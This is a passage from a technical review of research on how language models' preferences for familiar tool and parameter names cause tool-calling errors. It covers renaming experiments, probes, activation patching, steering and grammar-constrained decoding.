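The contrast doesn't prove that familiar names caused it, either. Tajdini and colleagues relabelled every tool on the list, so the model had no conventionally named tool to call instead. Uniform labels may also make it more obvious that the model has to copy from the list than one odd name among several ordinary ones would. Some BFCL requests come with only one tool, which makes the choice easy. Qwen3.5-4B also reasoned in writing before it answered, unlike the four stronger models in the other experiment.

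Numbered labels do much more harm when the descriptions are less specific. For *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) built more than 2,500 working tools from 11 databases and sorted them into three collections. They tested agents that call one tool at a time and read each result before the next call, then repeated the test with the names replaced by labels such as FUNC_1 and ARG_1.

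| Collection | Tools available per request | Calls needed per request | Requests completed with original names | Effect of numbered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate tool for each type of question | 125 | 1 | 32–50% | Fell by about 3% |
| General tools plus one for each database column | 49 | 2.9 | 5–17% | Fell to nearly zero |
| Seven general tools, such as filter_data | 7 | 2.7 | 6–15% | Fell to nearly zero |

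The collection with the longest lists lost the least, so the number of tools doesn't explain the difference. Elder and colleagues attribute it to the descriptions. A tool in the first collection might have the description "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", which identifies it without a name. The general tools have broader descriptions that are harder to match to a particular question.

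Other explanations are possible. The last two collections need several calls in the right order, so a small rise in errors per call can make most answers wrong. Completion rates were also so low to begin with that they had little room to fall. The description of sort_data refers to one of its parameters as "key_name", so if that parameter becomes ARG_2 and the description stays the same, the description uses a name that is no longer in the parameter list.

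Renaming may have hurt the agents by removing information they needed, without any interference from familiar names. A large drop in performance after renaming is therefore weak evidence of a prior unless the descriptions are clear enough to identify each tool.

### Random strings and nonsense words

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the test. Lin and colleagues replaced the function and parameter names in Seal-Tools with random strings, then tested xLAM-1B-fc, a small model trained for tool calling. Its performance "dropped significantly", even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. They concluded that the model relied too heavily on names, and then trained their own models with name randomisation.

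Their conclusion is plausible for a small model with a narrow training set, but random strings are also hard to reproduce, so a model could understand the description, choose the right tool and still misspell its name. An experiment with a text game suggests this can be a serious problem even for a much stronger model.

In the game from *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026), a model has to open a set of locked doors within a limited number of actions. It can search for the keys one by one, or combine two objects into a machine that supplies them. The doors, keys and other objects get new labels in every game, so that knowledge of similar games is less useful. To choose a labelling scheme, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues had Claude Opus play 40 games with each of three kinds of label.

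| Labels | Example | Games solved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | The model invented game mechanics |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | The model lost track of objects |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | Neither problem occurred |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and Opus sometimes played as if they were. In one game it made up a hint about fusing three objects, then a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault and a "wardbane" to destroy it. Judging by the model's written moves, words with no dictionary meaning can still bring associations with them. It is less clear whether these associations hurt performance, because 24 and 26 wins are too close to separate.

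With random strings, Opus misremembered what it was carrying and tried to use objects that did not exist. These errors resemble invented tool names, but they came from poor copying rather than a preference for familiar words. To tell whether familiarity caused a call to a nonexistent tool, researchers therefore need to look at which name the model wrote.

The comparison is limited evidence about tool calling. The labels referred to objects in a game rather than tools in a schema, and a game can last dozens of turns, while many tool requests need only one call. Single letters worked well partly because there were few objects to label.

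*RoTBench* (2024), a test by Junjie Ye and colleagues, corrupts tool and parameter names at several levels of severity. This can show how quickly performance declines as names get worse, but it is less useful for finding out why it declines, because a badly corrupted name may be less informative, less familiar and harder to copy all at once.

### Names that point to the wrong tool

A misleading name puts the familiar word and the correct action in direct opposition. Tajdini and colleagues tested this with AgentLM-7B, a model trained on records of other agents at work. It shops in WebShop, a simulated online store, through two actions called search and click. They kept the actions the same and changed only their names:

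| Names of the two actions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| search and click | 78.9 |
| Neutral labels | 75.7 |
| find and press | 5.5 |
| Swapped, so that each name suggests the other action | 0 |

Loss of information cannot explain this order, because "find" and "press" describe the actions better than neutral labels do, yet the agent almost completely failed with them. The agent may have written "search" out of habit because "find" is so close to it, and the store then rejected the command. The reward does not record which words the agent wrote, so it cannot confirm this.

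The neutral labels also had an advantage, because software replaced every mention of the old names, including those in earlier turns, and translated the agent's calls back. If the prompts with "find" and "press" still contained the old names, that could explain part of the gap. AgentLM is an extreme case, since its training on this task always used the same two names. The result with swapped names matches the zero accuracy of the older models tested with swapped Python functions.

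In a second test, Tajdini and colleagues made the misleading names less obvious. They added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct BFCL tool under a new name, so the original tool still worked but was now the worse choice. In one version, the user asked for the better option, for example a cost-effective one. In the other, the user stated no preference and only asked the model to describe the available tools. They ran both versions with the original names and with numbered labels, and counted a call as correct if it used the better tool.

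| Model and names | Unmodified lists | Better tool added, user asks for it | Better tool added, no stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original names | 63.7% | 24.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, numbered labels | 61.5% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original names | 84.2% | 83.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, numbered labels | 82.0% | 81.0% | 58.8% |

Numbered labels lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 2 points on the unmodified lists, where the original names were helpful, but raised it by 18 points when the user asked for the better option and the original name belonged to the worse tool. Removing the names should improve the model's choices only if they were misleading it.

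The newer Qwen3.5-4B behaved differently. When the user asked for the better option, it did slightly worse with numbered labels, so the original names were not misleading it. When the user stated no preference, the labels raised its score by 3.5 points, but choosing the original tool then is not really a mistake. We can't tell why the newer model was more resistant to the original names, because only two models were compared and they differ in several ways.

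### The comparison that isolates the prior

Of these designs, the test with a better tool comes closest to isolating the influence of a name. It presents the same choice with and without the original names, and removing them makes the task harder in every respect except one. However, Tajdini and colleagues assume that the original BFCL name is the one the model finds familiar, without checking what it writes when it has no tool list. Both tools are also on the list, so the test measures wrong-tool errors but doesn't measure how often a model invents a name.

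A test of invented names would need two replacements that are equally new and equally clear, only one of which departs from the name the model prefers. Qi and colleagues built similar pairs. For a model that preferred to call a weather tool `fetch_weather_info`, the replacements were `geo_obs_historical` and `retrieve_weather_data`. They matched the two kinds of replacement on how many characters differed from the preferred name, and treated only the first kind as a conflict. But they used the pairs to check a detector that reads the model's internal activations, and reported the detector's scores but no error rates.

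Error rates for these pairs would still be hard to interpret. The name retrieve_weather_data contains the word "weather", so it is both clearer and closer to the name the model usually writes, but it is not that name. A model that always wrote fetch_weather_info would get both versions wrong, so their error rates would not differ.

The simplest improvement would be to publish the names the models wrote, alongside the names they write without a tool list. Another approach is to compare requests that all have renamed tools but differ in how strongly the model prefers its own name for a tool. Qi and colleagues found more errors where that preference was stronger.

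## Measuring the names a model prefers, in its outputs and inside the network

In most experiments with renamed tools, researchers assume that a tool's original name is the one the model would choose by itself. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing the tool list, having models make the calls anyway, and counting the names the models wrote.

### Tool calls without a tool list

The test used 300 requests, 100 each from three public collections: BFCL, Seal-Tools and Glaive Function Calling V2. Six open models answered each request ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens. *Prior strength* is the share of the ten samples that use the most common tool name. If seven of the ten answers to the email request call send_email, two call send_mail and one calls compose_message, the prior strength is 0.7 and send_email is the familiar name.

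To measure preferences for parameter names, Qi and colleagues gave the models the tool's name but not its schema. They compared the parameter names in each sample with the most common set, dividing the number of names the two sets share by the number of distinct names across both. For example, {recipient, subject, message} and {to, subject, body} share one name out of five, so they score 0.2. If six samples used the first set and four used the second, the average score would be 0.68.

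Mean prior strength for tool names ranged from 0.61 in Mistral-7B to 0.78 in Qwen3.5-27B. For parameter names, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. In all three model families, the larger model had stronger preferences on both measures.

These are rough measurements. An observed share of seven in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A temperature below 1 also makes the most probable tokens appear more often than the model's own probabilities would. In the other direction, send_email and sendEmail count as different names, which understates how settled a preference is. (Peakedness, a measure that Lee and colleagues use, counts how many other samples have nearly the same spelling.)

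Prior strength also differs from the prior log-odds in the simple sum at the start. It measures how consistently a model writes its favourite name, but gives little information about how likely the model is to write the name the developer supplied. Ten samples would look the same whether the model writes msg_dispatch once in a thousand samples or once in a billion.

### When the schema contradicts the preference

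Qi and colleagues then built three versions of each tool list based on the model's preferences, all of which allow a correct call. In the aligned version, the correct tool has the name and parameters that the model favours. The tool-conflict version replaces it with an equivalent tool that has a different name and a reworded description but the same parameters. The parameter-conflict version keeps the favoured tool's name and description but changes the names or types of its parameters.

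They ranked the requests by prior strength and divided them into five groups of about 60. The table shows the tool-selection error rate.

| Model | Mean prior strength | Aligned, range over the five groups | Conflict, weakest preferences | Conflict, strongest preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 7.2–9.2% | 26.5% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.66 | 4.8–6.0% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 4.8–6.2% | 18.3% | 79.0% |
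| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 | 3.5–5.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 2.2–3.5% | 11.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 1.5–2.8% | 9.5% | 60.4% |

When the schema matched the model's preference, errors were rare regardless of how strong the preference was. When the two conflicted, errors increased with each increase in preference strength in all six models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 18% to 35%, 52%, 68% and finally 79%.

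Across models, however, stronger preferences go with fewer errors. Mistral-7B has the weakest preferences on average and the highest error rates, while Qwen3.5-27B has the strongest preferences and the lowest error rates. Prior strength therefore helps to predict which requests a given model will get wrong, but not which model will do worst. This is probably because the more capable models also make better use of the tool list, as the larger models did in some of the redefinition experiments.

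Parameters followed a similar pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, calls with an invented parameter name rose from 8.4% in the group with the weakest preferences to 35.0% in the group with the strongest. Value errors rose less, from 7.8% to 16.2%. This makes sense, because the right value, such as an email address, doesn't depend on which names the model prefers. Some of the rise in value errors may come from double counting, since an invented parameter name can also be counted as a value error.

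Across the six models, the reported correlations between prior strength and errors under conflict are 0.58 to 0.72 for tools, 0.50 to 0.64 for parameter names and 0.30 to 0.38 for values. These look too high given the published error rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports correlations of 0.68, 0.58 and 0.36, but the error rates for the five groups imply correlations with a yes-or-no outcome of about 0.44, 0.23 and 0.09. Averaging each request's outcome over repeated runs could explain part of the gap. Both sets of correlations are highest for tools and lowest for values, but the error rates are the safer guide to the size of the effect.

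### Lost information again

Lost information alone could explain why renaming hurt the agents that Elder and colleagues tested, but it is a less convincing explanation for the matched test. The replacements in all five groups follow the same rules, so they should remove roughly similar amounts of information. If lost information were the only cause, the error rates would be roughly equal across the groups, but in Llama-3.1-8B the last group's error rate is more than four times the first's. Requests with strong preferences are also not harder in general, because they caused no more errors than the rest in the aligned version.

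Lost information may still explain some of the errors. Even where Llama-3.1-8B's preferences were weakest, conflict raised its error rate from about 5% to 18%, and unclear new names could have caused much of the increase.

A subtler version of the objection also remains, because strong preferences were not randomly assigned to requests. A model may prefer send_email because the user wrote "send an email", and a name that repeats the user's words is also unusually informative. Replacing it could therefore remove more information than replacing a vaguer name. The tool-conflict version also changes the description, so the name is not the only difference. The published rates still don't show how often the models wrote their preferred names.

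One way to settle the matter would be to give the same tool list to two models of similar ability that prefer different names. If each model failed mainly on the tools whose supplied names differed from the ones it prefers, lost information could not be the reason, because both models would have received the same information.

### Reading the conflict from hidden states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden states determine the probabilities of the next token. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states.

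Qi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the aligned version of a request from the conflict version, using the hidden state at the last token before the model answers. They expanded the set to 1,200 requests, kept 240 for testing, and trained a separate probe for every layer. The best probes for tool conflicts, both around layer 20 of 32, were right 87.2% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy for parameter conflicts peaked a few layers later, at 79.4% and 76.8%.

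A probe might only be detecting odd names in the prompt. To test whether its score was also related to errors, the researchers looked at conflict prompts alone. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tool on 19.6% of the prompts in the lowest-scoring fifth and 81.2% of those in the highest-scoring fifth. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. The tool probes had AUROCs of 0.84 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen, and the parameter probes about 0.75.

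Two checks rule out simple shortcuts. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and probes that saw the request without the tool list reached only 51% to 53%. A third check used the matched pairs of replacement names described earlier, such as retrieve_weather_data and geo_obs_historical. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average conflict score was 0.24 for preferred names, 0.41 for new names with a similar meaning and 0.81 for new names with an unrelated form. So novelty accounts for some of the signal. The rest could reflect a conflict with habit or how obviously the name fits the request.

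Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a full answer would require changing the strength of a model's preference without changing the prompt. The probes cannot do this. They only show that the hidden state contains information that correlates with errors, and the model may not use that information when it chooses a name.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise a variable's role in a program, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value so far. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9, and giving the variables neutral names lowered it by less than 0.02. But when the researchers pushed a model's hidden states towards a given role as it wrote code, the programs often stopped working. Programs in which the variable's role changed and the tests still passed were not clearly more common than with random pushes.

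Conflict probes also don't measure how often conflicts occur in practice, because the researchers constructed the conflicts. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) examines probes for tool-call errors on ordinary benchmarks, where the most consistent mistake for most models is a wrong value. A detector trained on those errors would detect something other than name conflicts.

### Copying activations between prompts

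To find out whether a hidden state affects a model's output, a researcher has to change that state. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and sees what happens to the answer.

Wang applied this to the antonym items in the experiment on redefined words. A conflict prompt might define "small" as "big", so that the right answer is "big" and the familiar one is "tiny". In the neutral prompt, another word again replaces "small". In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the conflict run at up to three places: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the word in the question.

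Recovery is the share of the lost advantage that the patch restores. If the right answer leads by 6 nats in the neutral prompt and by 4 in the conflict prompt, a patch that raises the lead to 5 has a recovery of 0.5. Patching all three places gave average recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06. At the same layers, the best pair of places, which was always the defined word and the word in the question, gave 0.59 to 0.89.

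This doesn't mean that all three places are necessary at every layer. The defined word and the word in the question are the only tokens that differ between the prompts, so copying both near the start of the network is almost the same as giving the model the neutral prompt. The third place is more informative because its token is "big" in both prompts, so any difference there must come from what the model has computed about it from the context.

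Wang tested its role by taking the activation for that token from a different item while leaving the other two patches as they were. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. The changes in the scores of the two answers show why. These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B, in nats:

| Source of the copied activations | Right answer | Familiar answer | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three from the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
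| New meaning from another item, the rest from the same item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| All three from another item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

Support for the familiar answer fell every time, and it fell more in the two cases that failed. Reducing that support is not enough if support for the right answer falls even further. The same could apply to tools. A method that makes send_email less likely will not necessarily make the model write msg_dispatch, because the model may write a third name or fail to retrieve the supplied one.

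However, the swapped-in activation usually comes from an item with a different word as well as a different definition. The right answer might therefore lose support only because the patch brings in information about the wrong word. Wang notes that a fair comparison would need another item with the same answer. The experiment also covers only antonyms, where stronger priors did not predict more interference.

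### Misleading names in code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched larger models on a problem closer to tool use. They wrote 45 short Python functions whose names or comments describe what the code does. They then made two altered versions of each, one changing only the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and the other changing only the code, for example by testing for a remainder of 1 instead of 0. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to predict the output.

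Accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the description and the code disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.4% to 64.4% when the description changed and to 44.4% when the code changed. Many wrong answers were those the misleading description implied. The drop is this large partly because the researchers kept only functions that caused a conflict in at least one of the models.

They then copied activations between matching and conflicting versions, one position and one layer at a time. Patches at the altered word worked best around layer 2, and patches at the final token worked best around layers 23 to 26, both with a typical recovery of about 1. Both results are expected because an early patch at the altered word nearly restores the original word, and a late patch at the final token nearly copies the answer.

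Around layers 10 and 11, in the middle of the network, patches at a few other tokens in the code also shifted the answer, with a typical recovery of 0.52. In one example, where the conflict was between "even" and "odd", one of these tokens was the 0 in the remainder test. The model seems to combine the description with its reading of the code well before it produces an answer. The 0.52 figure somewhat overstates the effect, because it uses the best layer for each token and leaves out every token with a recovery below 0.3.

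A misleading description can therefore change how a model processes the code itself, which fits the earlier finding that misleading names do more harm than placeholders. The experiment does not measure how familiar the names were. "Even" and "odd" are both common words, so the conflict is between two parts of the prompt rather than between the prompt and a preference learned in training.

### Steering the choice of tool

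Wu and colleagues intervened on the model's choice of tool. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from two or three requests that needed it, taken at the last token before the tool's name. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a direction from the first tool to the second. They added a scaled copy of this direction once to the hidden state for a new request, then let the model write the call.

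On a list of 15 tools, this change made eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write the full name of the target tool in 56% to 78% of cases. Without it, they wrote the name in at most 1% of cases. Random changes of the same size switched at most 3 of 210 calls in the three models examined most closely.

In the last layer, the method does little more than raise the score of the name's first token, which is why it could not separate get_weather from get_news. It works differently earlier in the network. When Wu and colleagues removed the parts of each direction that directly raise the scores of tool names, at least 92% of the switches still worked in the middle layers of those three models, but almost none did in the last layer.

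The model seems to form part of its choice before it selects the first token of a name. If so, it could identify the right tool and still write the wrong name for it. That would match the error in the email example, though the experiment did not test familiar names against supplied ones. The choice also depends partly on names. Directions computed with the original names worked less well after the tools were renamed, and recomputing them with the new names restored much of the effect.

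Two smaller results bear more directly on familiarity. In one, the researchers supplied the tool's name and had the model fill in the parameters. When they replaced the schema's parameter names with labels such as p1 and p2, the share of calls that conformed to the schema fell from 70% to 10% in Gemma 3 4B, from 27% to zero in Qwen 3 4B and from 53% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels gave no hint of each parameter's meaning, but a model could have copied them without knowing what they meant. The test used only 30 calls per model, and many of the supplied tools did not suit the request.

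The other result shows how a model can invent a name. On two realistic tool lists, for an airline and a shop, steering failed to produce the target's name in 87 of 180 attempts. In 14 of these failures, the model wrote the target's first word but completed it into a name that was not on the list. In nine of those 14, it joined the first word to words from the original tool's name. For example, when asked to list airports, one model started with a word that did not fit and composed the plausible name get_all_airports instead of copying a real one.

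Qi and colleagues used this steering method to look for the prior itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the average difference in hidden states between requests with strong and weak preferences. They then split a steering vector meant to reduce tool errors into the part along this difference and the remainder.

The first part alone raised prior strength by 0.06. It lowered errors with the original tool lists by 2.8 points but raised the average error over all six versions by 0.9 points. The second part barely changed prior strength, and it lowered errors by 4.7 points with the original lists and by 0.5 points on average. Strengthening a habit should reduce errors when the schema is conventional and increase them when it is not, which matches the results for the first part. This is better evidence of a cause than a probe can give, although the effects are small and come from a single model.

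### Pretraining or later training

A model could learn to prefer certain names in pretraining, from text and code in which names like send_email are common. It could also learn these preferences later, when developers train it to call tools, because the training examples have their own naming conventions.

Base models already show interference from familiar words, which is evidence that the interference comes from pretraining. In Wang's experiment, instruction-tuned models showed 0.74 nats less of it, other things being equal. Each tenfold increase in a measure of how much the words differed in frequency predicted 0.65 nats more interference. However, these were ordinary English words, and the measure was not a count from any model's training data. No study appears to have counted tool names in a training corpus and compared the counts with the strength of models' priors for those names.

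Base models also seem to distinguish between tools before they can call them reliably. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the base version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the correct tool name for only 3% of BFCL requests, compared with 92% for the instruction-tuned version. Yet the correct tool could be identified from the base model's hidden states 75% of the time. Later training may therefore have taught the model to express a distinction it could already make. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states just reflect the topic of the request, since a small text-matching model given only the request scored 81%. Under either explanation, the results don't show which name the base model would prefer.

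The case that later training contributes to the preference rests on experiments that add more training. Qi and colleagues applied three published training methods, all with conventionally named tools, and prior strength rose by 0.07 to 0.14. They included only the 76% to 84% of requests for which the favourite name stayed the same. This excludes the cases where the old favourite weakened most, so the true increase is probably smaller.

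The shopping agent that Tajdini and colleagues tested is a more extreme example. It failed when "search" and "click" were renamed "find" and "press". Pretraining can hardly explain this failure, because all four words are common.

The choice of training examples may also matter. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models trained on three sets of function-calling data. On 240 requests that no available tool could handle, the models wrongly called a tool 17, 11 and 6 times. In each case, the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called lawsuit_search when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The counts are small, though, and some training sets may make a model more likely to call any tool, whatever its name.

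Later training can also reduce invented names. In *ToolScan* (2024), models trained to call software functions generally invented fewer function and parameter names than chat models such as Vicuna. This is compatible with the increase in prior strength, because training on tool calls can make a model more likely to use the listed names while also strengthening its preference for conventional ones. A test in which the listed names are conventional would show only the improvement.

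Both stages probably contribute, but elicitation cannot show how much each one does. It measures the finished model, and all six models in the main test had already been instruction-tuned. A preference for send_email looks the same whether the model learned it from public code or from a few thousand examples of tool calls. To separate the two, researchers would need to repeat the ten-sample test on the base, instruction-tuned and tool-trained versions of one model. If they also had the training data, they could check whether each change in preference matched the names used in that stage of training.

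## Structured output when a grammar enforces the schema

Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the schema, so a model can't write a name the schema doesn't include, such as a familiar send_email. It doesn't change the model's preference for that name, which can still lead the model to choose the wrong tool from the schema.

### How a grammar restricts the output

The process starts with a schema. In the email example, the schema might require a JSON object whose "name" field is either msg_dispatch or search_recipes. Programmers call such a fixed list of permitted values an enum. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which outputs are valid, and compiles the grammar into a form it can check quickly.

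At each step, the software takes the model's probability p(v) for each token v and works out V, the set of tokens that could continue a valid output from that point. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in V, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

Z is the sum of p(v) over the tokens in V, the share of probability the model already assigned to valid tokens.

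Sometimes the grammar allows only one continuation. After the opening brace, for example, it may allow only the field "name", which then appears regardless of the probability the model assigned it. Inside the text of the email, the grammar allows almost anything.

A finished call therefore can't contain a tool name that isn't on the list. If the grammar also covers the inputs, the call can't contain an invented parameter name either. The call will also parse, unless the model reaches its length limit partway through. But the grammar doesn't ensure that the model picks the permitted tool the user needs or enters the right email address.

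### When the grammar forbids the familiar name

Suppose a model is about to name a tool for the email request. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| First token | Name it would begin | Without the grammar | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | send_email | 0.90 | 0 |
| search | search_recipes | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| msg | msg_dispatch | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Anything else | None on the list | 0.04 | 0 |

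The two permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.06, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.06. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model calls search_recipes. The grammar has replaced an invented name with a call to the wrong tool, which may be harder to notice. A program that receives send_email can report an unknown function and let the model try again, but it will run search_recipes as a normal call.

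The grammar removed a competitor without changing the odds between the permitted names. "search" was twice as likely as "msg" both before and after, so the grammar added no evidence for msg_dispatch. If the two probabilities had been swapped, the same grammar would have produced the right call. The result therefore depends on the model's second choice, which prior strength doesn't measure.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, ran a small experiment that resembles this example. They asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the grammar forbade both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% in Qwen3.5-4B. The models' second choices usually, but not always, had the intended meaning. A tool list should make the choice easier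 in one respect, because it describes the permitted names, while the prompt in this experiment never mentioned the substitutes.

Enforcement is riskier when several tool names begin the same way. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a user asks how to say a sentence in Amharic, and the tool list includes translateAmharic, translateToHebrew, translateHausa and translateIgbo. If a developer renamed the Amharic tool so that it no longer started with "translate", the grammar would still allow "translate" as a first token because the other three names begin with it. If the model then generated that familiar token, the grammar would block "Amharic" and allow only the tools for the wrong languages.

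Rescaling the probabilities of whole outputs instead of single tokens would avoid this, and *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that aim to do so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "translate" has a probability of 0.90 and the new name 0.05, and that after "translate" the three remaining languages share a probability of 0.001. Rescaling one token at a time leads to a wrong tool 95% of the time. Rescaling whole names leads to the right tool 98% of the time, because the wrong names had a combined probability of only 0.0009. The exact calculation is impractical for long outputs, but software could easily score every name on a short tool list.

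Even the simpler method doesn't make the right name less likely. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a grammar can only raise the probability of the correct answer or leave it unchanged, under certain conditions. If Y is the correct answer and has T tokens, then

probability of Y with the grammar = probability of Y without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so the result can't be smaller than the original probability. In the email example, msg_dispatch rises from 0.02 to 0.33, although search_recipes rises just as steeply. The proof requires that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer be the same with and without the grammar, and that the grammar allow the correct answer. Much of the disagreement about whether grammars reduce accuracy comes from experiments that don't meet these conditions.

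### Tests with a fixed list of tool names

Lee and colleagues tested this kind of enforcement on four small models, using RoTBench and MetaTool, a set of 4,287 requests involving 199 tools. The grammar allowed only the listed tool names and a few special values, such as "None" for requests that no tool could handle. Each cell shows accuracy without the grammar, then with it.

| Model | RoTBench, one tool | MetaTool, similar tools | MetaTool, user scenarios | MetaTool, no suitable tool | MetaTool, several tools |
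|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 → 65.7% | 48.7 → 65.9% | 55.3 → 80.3% | 83.6 → 60.9% | 75.1 → 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 → 78.1% | 59.6 → 64.2% | 74.4 → 81.0% | 78.3 → 78.4% | 78.3 → 83.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 → 62.9% | 55.0 → 55.1% | 58.6 → 70.2% | 43.6 → 72.3% | 79.1 → 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 → 64.8% | 61.5 → 66.3% | 73.9 → 81.7% | 53.5 → 66.2% | 78.7 → 74.3% |

Scores improved in 18 of the 20 comparisons. On RoTBench, the Qwen models gained the most. Lee and colleagues think these gains came from removing format errors, and another test supports their view. When software replaced each unlisted name with the most similar listed one, Qwen2.5-7B's score stayed at 49.5%, so few of its failures can have been readable calls with a slightly wrong name.

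The same experiment suggests how much familiarity matters once the grammar makes invented names impossible. Without the grammar, renaming the tools and parameters to suit each model raised tool selection on RoTBench by 6 to 11 points. With the grammar, the same renaming lowered it by 1 to 4 points in three models and raised it by 6 in the fourth. Familiar names may therefore have helped on RoTBench mainly by preventing invalid calls. But the test has only 105 requests, so one point is about one request. On MetaTool's similar tools, the renaming still added about 4 points in three of the four models with the grammar in place.

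The grammar harmed Qwen2.5-3B the most, making it much worse at recognising that no tool was suitable. Lee and colleagues suggest that a list of permitted names makes a model more likely to choose one of them even when none fits. This doesn't explain why the same scores rose by 29 and 13 points in the Llama models.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) examined this problem more closely with 200 pairs of MetaTool requests. In each pair, one version had a suitable tool among ten candidates and the other did not. Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, answered in three ways: freely, freely but stopping at the end of the first line, and with a grammar that allowed only the ten tool names or "None". Each model received the requests in English and Korean, which gave six sets of results.

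The grammar improved the choice of tool in every set compared with free answers. But when no tool was suitable, accuracy fell clearly in four of the six sets, by as much as 29.5 points, and rose clearly in none. Part of the change came from cutting answers short. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. Across the experiment, the grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but 545 of the original outputs had contained no readable answer. So in most of these cases the grammar corrected the form of the answer, and there is little sign that it improved the model's judgement.

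These losses do not contradict the proof, even though the prompts were identical and the grammar allowed "None", because the grammar excluded some answers that would have counted as correct. The scoring accepted a free answer that contained "None" within a longer sentence, as long as no tool name came before it, but the grammar did not allow such sentences. Under the grammar, a model that was about to begin a sentence of explanation had to choose immediately between "None" and a tool name.

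Janghoon Lee also measured how much probability the grammar removed at the first token. The amount removed predicted how much an answer's quality fell only above about 0.48, where it was a strong predictor. In the invented email example, the grammar removes 0.94. Conflicts over names could therefore be among the cases where enforcement is most likely to do harm, though Lee used small models and did not test renamed tools.

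### How an enforced field name affects its value

A grammar can force a model to write an unfamiliar parameter name, but the name may still affect what comes next, because later tokens depend on forced text as much as on text the model generates freely. If the grammar requires `content_payload` instead of `message` in an email call, the model might write the same email, or it might write something that looks more like a block of data.

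In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) tested whether field names have this effect. Seven open models solved maths problems and returned a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The reasoning field had either the neutral name "steps" or a long instruction, "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le used the instruction as the field name in the prompt's schema, the grammar, both, or neither.

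The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The first column of figures shows accuracy with the neutral name in both places, and the others show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Neutral name | Instruction in grammar only | Instruction in prompt only | Instruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | +4.3 | +2.6 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | +7.8 | +2.9 | +6.8 |
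| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | +6.4 | +13.6 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6% | +2.2 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | +6.0 | +4.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | −12.1 | +3.0 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | −3.2 | +2.7 | +3.3 |

Changing only the enforced field name made a statistically clear difference to accuracy in all seven models, but not always in the same direction. When the instruction was only in the grammar, the prompt and the output used different names for the same field. This mismatch may explain why Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy, since the same instruction raised its accuracy by 8 points when it appeared in both the prompt and the grammar. But a mismatch isn't always harmful, because accuracy rose in every model when the instruction was only in the prompt, which also created a mismatch.

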